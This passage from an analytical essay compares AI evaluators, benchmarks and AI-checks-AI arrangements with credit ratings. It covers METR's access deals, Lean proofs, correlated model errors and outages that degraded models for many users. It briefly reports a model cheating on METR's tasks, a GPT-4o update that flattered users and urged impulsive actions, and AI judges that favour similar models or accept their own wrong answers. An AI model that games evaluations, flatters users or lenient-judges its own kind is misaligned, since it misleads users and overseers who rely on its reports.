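| Publisher of a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) | A model's results on those tasks | The tasks may not resemble the buyer's |
| Independent evaluator | A model's abilities, or a developer's case that its models are safe | It often needs the developer's permission to see the evidence |
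| Government institute | Security risks from the most capable models | It doesn't grade ordinary work |
| Commercial auditor | A developer's models and safety practices | The developer usually chooses it |
| Vendor | Its own models and its staff's experience with them | It is selling the product |
| Buyer | The delivered work | Checking is expensive and may need expertise |

A bond rating, for all its faults, applies to a particular security and depends on the assets in its pool. A benchmark score applies to a model, and the publisher usually calculates it before the buyer's task exists. The score is more like a rating of a mortgage lender than of a mortgage. If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks of some kind, a hundred deliveries all come with the same 80% score, including the twenty or so that are bad. Benchmark scores can therefore help the buyer choose between models, but they can replace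 inspection only for narrow kinds of work in which models almost never fail.

METR's time horizon is probably the nearest thing AI has to a common grading scale, and its critics object to how METR built it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 66 of the 170 tasks in the original set take people no more than 30 seconds. It argues that METR should have led with a different graph, based on tasks closer to the real work of software engineers, and that the measure would then have had much less impact. A buyer who knows only the headline number doesn't see such choices, which can change it greatly. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated.

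METR did not consider either figure robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. That was a reasonable use of the evidence, and METR was open about it. But it resembles how the CDO groups relied on ratings from elsewhere in the agency, except that here the scores came from the product's developer. Someone who treats METR's conclusion and OpenAI's scores as two separate opinions counts some of the evidence twice.

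### What evaluators give up for access

Rating agencies charge the companies they rate, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have, however, given it access to models and free use of them. The paper also lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developers. The other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement.

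An evaluator needs the developer to grant access to an unreleased model, although this access is not a fee. The developer can refuse or set conditions on what the evaluator publishes. METR carried out its June evaluation under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published summary.

METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. METR thought it reasonable for a developer to check that a report doesn't reveal the developer's technical secrets. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust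 formal oversight".

The terms of a later assessment let METR tell readers more. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But this time METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

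Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if the report could not have appeared otherwise.

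An outsider therefore has to trust METR's reading of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. The best reason to trust it is that METR has published unwelcome findings about a company it depends on for access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the small sample and framing of a staff survey the report relied on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic kept giving METR access after the May review and extended that access in October. By contrast, a rating agency that lost a CDO deal by being strict lost the fee and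 left no public record of its opinion.

### Whether more judges would help

Anthropic has begun to use several evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access much like an employee's, and that the company was also working with the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise and to be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company, for example. But Anthropic still chooses the evaluators, and a developer with several to choose from could in principle favour the most lenient. This is less dangerous than ratings shopping because a developer doesn't need an evaluator's approval to sell ordinary AI work and so has less to gain from a flattering verdict.

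A seller of AI work can shop among benchmarks much more easily than a bond issuer can shop among rating agencies. If ten benchmarks measure the same ability with independent errors of about 5 points each, the highest of the ten scores will be nearly 8 points too high on average, and the seller can advertise that one. Buyers can protect themselves by deciding which benchmarks matter before looking at the scores.

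Adding judges also helps less if they make the same mistakes. The average of ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is about as accurate as the average of two independent judges. AI evaluators have a good deal in common. METR works with Britain's AI Security Institute, belongs to a consortium under the American standards agency NIST, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. These ties spread scarce expertise, but they can also spread errors in a shared method. Shared funders could also link evaluators. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months in 2026. A donor who supported several evaluators could influence which questions they all study, although a donor has less reason than a seller to want a generous evaluation.

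Competition among judges may even lower their standards. Benmelech and Dlugosz cite research by Becker and Milbourn showing that corporate bond ratings became friendlier to issuers and less informative after Fitch began to compete seriously with Moody's and S&P. The most useful additional judge for a buyer of AI work therefore has different tests and a different source of income, and preferably looks at the delivered work.

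### Proposals for better judges

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposed a way to let private regulators compete without rewarding the most lenient. A government would license the regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from them. It would set the results the regulators have to achieve, such as a maximum accident rate, and let them choose their methods. A regulator whose clients missed the targets could lose its licence. Clark worked for OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, so he comes from the industry the proposal would regulate.

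The companies would choose and pay their regulators, much as issuers chose and paid the rating agencies, but the government would judge the regulators by results. This is a sensible answer to ratings shopping where results are quick and easy to count, as with accidents involving self-driving cars. It is much weaker where results take years to appear. For example, a government that had supervised the rating agencies by counting failed AAA securities would have found few until 2007.

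*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) concentrates on how much an auditor gets to see. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

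The scale grades the inspection as well as its result. That would have been useful in 2006, when the agencies could rate both a corporate bond and a CDO-squared AAA on very different grounds. A reader of an AI audit would know whether the auditor had spent a few weeks with a model or had watched the company's systems all year. But both proposals cover developers and the safety of their systems. A company with excellent safety practices can still sell an agent that writes poor market studies, and no assurance level would reveal that.

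### Official testing in late 2026

A government test could become a standard gatekeeper if developers had to pass it before they could sell a model. Britain's test had not become one by early December 2026. *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), a written answer from the Foreign Office dated 3 December, states that the AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before release. But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. A developer that can decline the test isn't bound by it the way a fund manager was bound by a minimum-rating rule.

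Governments and companies are nevertheless moving towards common expectations. Anthropic and other developers have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In answer to a UK parliamentary question, the Foreign Office said the British institute will publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. The question also mentioned proposals to let the American government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI on safety grounds.

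Even a compulsory test of this kind would be a poor guide to the quality of AI work, because it would check for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Buyers might still treat a pass as a general mark of quality, as investors did when they assumed that AAA meant the same on a CDO as on a corporate bond. A purchasing department could make this worse by adopting a rule that accepts work from any approved model without further checks, even though the test had not assessed that work.

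## How far can automatic tests and other AI systems replace the buyer's own inspection?

Unlike a benchmark score or an official test of the model, an automatic check can examine the actual work the buyer received. How much inspection it saves depends on the kind of check. A proof checker can establish whether a mathematical argument is correct, but software tests show only whether a program works in the cases their author thought to try. For open-ended work such as a market study, the buyer can have another AI system review it, but that system may miss the same errors as the one that did the work.

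### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof is detailed enough for a computer to check every step against the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that already have formal proofs.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

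The communities had confirmed four things. The hypothesis was stated correctly in Lean, because the statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had found Alpöge's theorem identical to Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files on the University of Waterloo's servers showed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A 76,000-line version, which Anthropic staff and Claude posted five days after the original, also passed.

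Mathematicians can build on the hypothesis without understanding its proof. Rubinstein is still writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, and the 265-page second draft reduces the argument to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), no researcher can personally verify every result that new work requires, so mathematicians have tended to rely on people they know and journals they trust. A formal proof removes the need for that trust because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat a Lean check. Investors in 2006 had nothing comparable, since a AAA grade was only as reliable as the agency's judgment.

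The buyer must still confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog about formal mathematics, gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that statement, which would expose the mistake, but it would accept a valid proof of a true statement that is weaker than the buyer intended.

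In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a buyer who saw only that the code passed could easily assume so. One of the papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves one of the paper's corollaries.

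Reading the statement can also be a large job. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its definition was already in Mathlib. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the relevant definitions took up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

The checking software can have faults too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof, after AI models became very good at finding them. The usual defence is to run several independently written checkers in the hope that no two have the same bug. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The rating agencies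 offered investors several opinions, but no such assurance about the models behind them.

Many ordinary jobs have a part that the buyer can specify exactly. A company that has moved to a new database wants every record in the old one to appear in the new one with the same values, and a short script can compare them all. If a few hundred customer records are missing, the company finds out before it accepts the work, when otherwise the loss might have gone unnoticed for years. The script turns the accuracy of the transfer from a credence quality into a search quality. Nobody can write a similar script to check whether a market study reached a sensible conclusion.

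### Tests that software can pass without being good enough

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the test's author expected. Developers often use these tests to grade AI agents. A well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a problem counts as solved if the agent's change to the code passes the tests. METR (2026) investigated how many of these passing changes the projects' maintainers would accept.

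METR recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a project) from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and judged each as they would in their normal work. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written a change.

Maintainers can also disagree about good work, so METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

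A buyer who looked only at the test results would have accepted all of the rejected changes. Some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which matters mainly to whoever maintains the code later. Others broke unrelated parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem.

METR doesn't take this as proof that agents can't do better work. Each agent had one attempt, without the chance to respond to criticism that a human developer normally has. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automatic tools. The results are therefore better evidence about what a pass means than about what today's agents can do.

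A failed test was much more informative than a passed one. The maintainers looked at 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the grader had rejected a valid fix. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes and 60 pass. The buyer can discard the other 40 with little risk, but still has to read the 60 that passed, because about 30 of them aren't good enough.

Other tests may reject more good work than these did, because people had screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that were unfair to valid solutions. OpenAI warns that developers of open-source projects write tests to confirm one specific change, so a different solution may fail even if it is correct. A buyer who relies on tests therefore has to check them too, though usually only once for each kind of job.

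### A cheap second reading

There may be no useful test for a market study. The buyer can instead give the study and its several hundred source documents to a second AI system, called an AI checker, and ask it to find errors in the first system's work. The checker can read everything in a small fraction of the time a human analyst would take, and its cost is closer to that of running the first agent than to an analyst's fee.

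An AI checker can go back to the original documents every time. If a study rests on five datasets that earlier reviewers approved, the checker can examine all five again instead of treating them as settled. Investors in 2006 had no close equivalent. They could get a second rating of a CDO, but it didn't involve a fresh look at the mortgages, and it was too expensive for investors to review the individual loans themselves.

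An AI checker can read every page and still miss the error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people judge AI checkers by their average performance, which can hide systematic failures. A checker that is right 90% of the time might miss one type of error nearly every time, such as a figure that comes from the right table but the wrong year. If the agent that did the work also tends to make that error, the 90% average is a poor measure of how safe the buyer is. A proof checker's guarantee, by contrast, covers each proof.

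The value of a second reading depends on how often the producer and the checker are wrong about the same things. Researchers call this correlated error and have measured it in several ways that aren't interchangeable.

### How similar are the models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third that random choice would produce. In a larger collection, of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

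One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, so even unrelated models would sometimes both choose it. Whatever the reason for the agreement, a buyer who compares two models' answers gets no warning when both give the same wrong one. These percentages don't show how often both models are wrong, so they can't be used as the correlation in the formula for joint failures.

The same researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to office work. They measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, they estimate a correlation of about 0.65 between these errors. That is high, but this measure treats a human's subjective rating as the truth. If the human rater was unusually strict about some résumé, every model would appear to make the same mistake.

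An AI checker has to judge someone else's answer, which is a different task from answering the question. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions from 14 fields. The judges did not see the correct answers. The models had also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to measure each model's actual accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

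All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a much smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. The judges were all open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the bias tended to be stronger in the smaller ones. A buyer who uses a much stronger judge today may see less of it.

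Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Kim's group found this even among models from different companies with different designs. This may be partly because good models no longer fail on easy questions, so their remaining errors are on questions that are hard or misleading for everyone. But a buyer most needs a second opinion on those questions.

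A model seems to be especially bad at checking its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient it was in general and how convincing each model's errors were.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) provides the most direct estimate of the correlation used in the joint-failure formula. Fifteen open-weight models from five families classified the same claims from five datasets as true or false. The correlation between their errors was 0.25 on average, and a typical pair of models classified the same 13.3% of the false claims as true.

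If the errors had been independent, the pair would still have accepted 9.3% of the false claims, compared with the measured 13.3%. About 70% of the shared mistakes would therefore have happened without any correlation, because the models were wrong so often. The 13.3% is corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes" too readily. Without that correction, a pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims. A buyer who asks a checker only whether a piece of work is correct may get answers with the same bias.

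Gorbett's models judged ready-made claims rather than one another's work, and the three researchers note that this may affect how strongly the errors correlate. The models also had to answer immediately, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in the six that could do it. Current checkers that reason before answering may make fewer errors, but it isn't clear from this study whether their remaining errors would be more correlated or less.

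A much higher figure comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model gave a probability, and its error was that probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

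This doesn't mean that the models shared 77% of their mistakes, because an event that nobody could have foreseen raises the correlation even if every forecast was reasonable. For example, if one forecaster always says 30% and another always says 40%, their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, because both errors vary only with the outcome. But bad luck can't explain all of the correlation. The human forecasters on Metaculus had about half the average squared error of the best model, so at least some of the errors the models shared were avoidable.

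### What a checker removes

Suppose a producer does bad work in 10% of cases and a checker gives the wrong verdict in 10% of cases. The buyer accepts bad work when both fail, and the formula from the two-bond example gives the chance of that. The table shows the results for 100 jobs, 10 of which are bad before checking.

| Correlation between errors | Bad jobs that pass | Bad jobs that the checker catches | Share of accepted jobs that are bad |
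|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 6.75 | 3.8% |
| 0.77 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 8.3% |

The last row is only an illustration, because Spiro measured errors in probabilities rather than yes-or-no mistakes. The middle row is an approximation, because Gorbett's models weren't reviewing each other's work. By the table's rough estimates, a correlation of 0.25 lets through more than three times as much bad work as a buyer would expect from an independent checker.

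The checker also rejects good jobs, and because the two error rates are equal here, it rejects as many good jobs as bad ones in every row. With a correlation of 0.25, it flags 13.5 jobs in 100, half of them good. The buyer has to inspect, redo or discard the flagged jobs, which is still far less work than inspecting all 100.

### Does AI checking create false confidence?

Catalini and colleagues call AI checking of AI work a "tempting shortcut" that creates false confidence. In their model, the cost of checking a task is the lower of the human and machine costs. Machine checks get cheaper as computing power grows, so more tasks become cheap enough to check, and the measured share of checked work looks good. But if the AI doing the work and the AI checking it have the same blind spots, their shared errors keep accumulating without appearing in the official figures.

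They represent this with a factor that multiplies the rate at which AI systems drift away from what people want. They assume the factor is much larger than 1 and don't estimate it from data. The closest equivalent in the table is the ratio of the bad work that passes to the bad work an independent checker would let through, which is 3.25 in the middle row and 7.9 in the last.

A correlated checker still removes many errors. It catches about two-thirds of the bad jobs at a correlation of 0.25 and a fifth at 0.77. This is better than no check, but much worse than a buyer who assumes independence would expect.

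Which comparison matters depends on what the buyer does next. A buyer who used to accept every job without inspecting it accepted 10 bad jobs in 100. With the checker in the middle row, this buyer would have to commission about three times as much work to accept 10 bad jobs again. A second buyer inspected every job in person and caught 80% of the bad ones, which left 2 in 100. If this buyer switches to the checker believing it will leave 1, the number actually rises to 3.25. The false-confidence argument applies to the second buyer, and to the first only if the volume of work grows very quickly.

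The second buyer would do better to keep inspecting, but to inspect fewer jobs. In this example, 10% of all jobs are bad, compared with 3.8% of the jobs the checker approves and half of those it rejects. The buyer can spend most of the inspection time on the rejected jobs and look at a random sample of the approved ones. In this arrangement, only the sample can reveal errors that the producer and the checker share.

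Experiments support the claim that imperfect checkers can help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. They measured the gain from having a producer keep trying until a checker accepts an answer, defined as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share that are correct without a check. On the figures in the table above, this gain would be 8.8 percentage points with independent errors, 6.2 at a correlation of 0.25 and 1.7 at 0.77.

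In Lu's experiments, checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked itself. The gains were largest on mathematical and logical problems. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. This supports part of what Catalini and colleagues fear, since a company that uses one strong model for everything would get the least from its checks. However, Lu's models had at most 72 billion parameters, and every problem had a known answer, whereas a checker can go wrong in more ways on an open-ended study.

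### Choosing a checker

Lu's evidence suggests that the buyer should use a checker from another company. Gorbett and colleagues found less support for this. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both probes labeled true barely changed, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

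Lu's checkers read solutions that other models had written, so a checker from the same family read reasoning similar in style to its own. Gorbett's models saw only short claims that none of them had written. A buyer's situation is more like the one in Lu's study. Using a checker from another family is a sensible precaution that costs little, but it can't make up for a checker that is often wrong.

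The general form of the joint-failure formula, for a producer with error rate p₁ and a checker with error rate p₂, shows the trade-off:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a producer fails on 10% of jobs. A checker with a 10% error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 with the producer's, lets through 3.25 bad jobs per 100 jobs. A checker with a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.4 lets through 3.1. The more accurate checker is slightly better at catching bad jobs, even though its errors are more correlated with the producer's. It also rejects far fewer good jobs, about 2 per 100 jobs instead of nearly 7.

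Adding more checkers is a weaker remedy than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

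independent ones. By the same formula, no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the best model beat the majority. People often disagree about such sentences too, which limits how far the result applies to questions with clear answers.

The panel was more useful for choosing which items a person should check. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right only about 63% of the time, so a buyer with limited time could start there. But 29 of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, and nine independent judges of this quality would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

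### Asking for evidence instead of a verdict

The buyer can also catch some errors without knowing the right answer, by asking a model about both a claim and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. On the datasets where they could form such pairs, and with the bias towards "yes" removed, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. It misses errors where a model consistently accepts the wrong claim and rejects the right one. For a market study, the buyer could ask the checker separately whether the sources support a conclusion and whether they support its opposite.

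A stronger approach is to have the AI system run a check whose result doesn't depend on its judgment. Rubinstein ran the Waterloo check of the Riemann proof with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude had therefore helped both to find the proof and to check it, a combination that the studies of self-checking give reason to distrust. This mattered little here because the result came from the proof checkers, which Claude only helped to run. The scripts are public, so anyone can repeat the check, and several other people reached the same result on their own machines.

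A modest version of this is possible in ordinary work. The checker of a market study can list each figure it disputes, with the exact passage in the source and a calculation that a spreadsheet can repeat. The buyer can then settle each dispute in a minute or two without trusting either system. The checker can do the same for figures it approves, and a buyer who checks a random sample of these will also catch some of the errors that both systems missed. The study's conclusions are harder to check this way, because two careful readers can accept every number and still disagree about whether the investment is a good one.

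## Could AI work fail all at once, as mortgages did?

A buyer can estimate how many bad jobs get through on average by inspecting a random sample of accepted work, but the sample may not show whether those bad jobs will turn up one at a time or all together. Mortgage losses in 2007 and 2008 were so large because falling house prices made loans go bad together, so it matters whether anything could make AI work fail in the same way.

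### How one shock reached every pool

Subprime lending, or lending to borrowers with weak credit, grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. Coval and colleagues report that the loans also became riskier, with more debt relative to the value of the house and less documentation. While house prices rose, a borrower in trouble could usually sell or take out a new loan. Once prices fell, many borrowers owed more than their houses were worth and could do neither, so defaults rose in many pools at once.

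Pooling protects investors well against bad luck that strikes borrowers separately, such as one borrower among thousands losing a job. But it does nothing about a risk that all the borrowers share, and in a very large, diversified pool that is the only risk left. Coval and colleagues compare buying a senior tranche to selling insurance against a collapse of the whole economy, because the investor earns a little extra in ordinary years and loses heavily in the worst ones. The rating doesn't reflect this, because it measures the size of the expected loss and not when the loss is likely to come.

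The pools were also less diverse than they looked. In the average CDO of asset-backed securities that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined, 70% of the underlying securities were residential mortgage or home equity securities, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs that depended on housing. About three quarters of the collateral came from mortgages made in 2005 and 2006. An index of BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007 fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

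Borrowed money made the damage worse. Suppose an investor buys $100 of securities with $10 of savings and $90 of loans. If the securities lose 3% of their value, the investor has $97 of securities and only $7 of savings left. If lenders still insist on $1 of savings for every $10 of securities, the investor can keep only $70 of them and has to sell the other $27, nine times the original $3 loss. Those sales push down the prices of similar securities, which forces some other investors to sell too. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) describe how this loop can turn a modest local shock into a widespread bust.

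### Which links does AI work have?

Most AI work has nothing like that loop. The success of a coding task doesn't depend on house prices, and a company that rejects the code doesn't have to sell anything or make anyone else's code worth less. If a thousand companies each receive a bad market study, the total loss is the sum of a thousand separate losses, which may be large but doesn't cause further losses. The nearest equivalent is copying, which spreads a fault in one piece of code to every program that reuses it, but not to other programs.

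AI work can still have a common cause of failure. Many buyers use the same few models, so a faulty update to one model can reach all of its users within a day. Several models may run on the same software, so a bug in it could affect them all. The studies of correlated errors also found that models from different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes. These mistakes can appear without an update, whenever enough buyers commission the kind of work that exposes them.

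### A thousand tasks

A small correlation matters a great deal when there are many tasks. Suppose a company commissions 1,000 tasks that each have a 2% chance of failing, so that 20 fail on average. With n tasks, a failure rate of p and a correlation of ρ between the failures of any two tasks, the number of failures has a standard deviation of

√(n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The average batch has 20 failures. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is 4.4, so nearly every batch has between 10 and 30 failures, and fewer than one in 10,000 has 40 or more. If the correlation between failures (ρ) is 0.05, the average is still 20, but the standard deviation is about 32.

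A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice in any two tasks. When one fails, the chance that the other fails rises from 2% to 6.9%. But a batch of 1,000 tasks contains 499,500 pairs, and a small correlation across all of them makes failures cluster. With these figures, about 17 tasks could fail in 99 of every 100 batches, and about 331 in the other one. A company that has run 50 batches has a 60% chance of never having seen a bad one, and will probably think its agent is slightly more reliable than it is.

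When failures are correlated, commissioning more work does little to reduce the variation in the failure rate. With a correlation of 0.05, going from 1,000 tasks to a million lowers the standard deviation of the failure rate only from 3.2 percentage points to 3.1. If failures were independent, it would fall from 0.44 points to 0.014. Correlated defaults limit the benefit of adding loans to a mortgage pool in the same way.

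Individual buyers may hardly notice the problem. If 100 companies each buy ten of the 1,000 tasks, the correlation raises the standard deviation of each company's number of failures from 0.44 to 0.53. That gives any one company little reason to worry, even though the companies together still face the bad batch.

### Faults that reached many users

The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both described cases in which one change made a model worse for many people.

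OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automatic evaluations had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

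Anthropic took longer to find three faults later that year. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that one fault, starting on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too.

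The second fault put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. The third came from a bug in a shared compiler, which translates the models' code for Google's chips. The bug could make a model drop the most probable next word. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed that Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 might also have been affected. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug by accident until Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had solved the original problem.

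Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell these reports from the usual complaints, and it didn't investigate until late in the month. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse for different reasons. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. A bug then made the agent discard its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour, so it kept working with less and less memory of why it was doing what it did. The third change was an instruction to write briefly, which made the code worse.

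| Change | Introduced | Undone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | about 29 April | 5 |
| Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (first fix) | 30 |
| Stray characters and syntax errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler bug | 25 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 10 to 18 |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
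| Claude Code discarding its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write briefly | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Companies don't always publish this much. OpenAI's early notice about its 27 October problem, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), listed three affected services but gave no cause or scale. "Degraded performance" could equally mean slow answers or bad ones.

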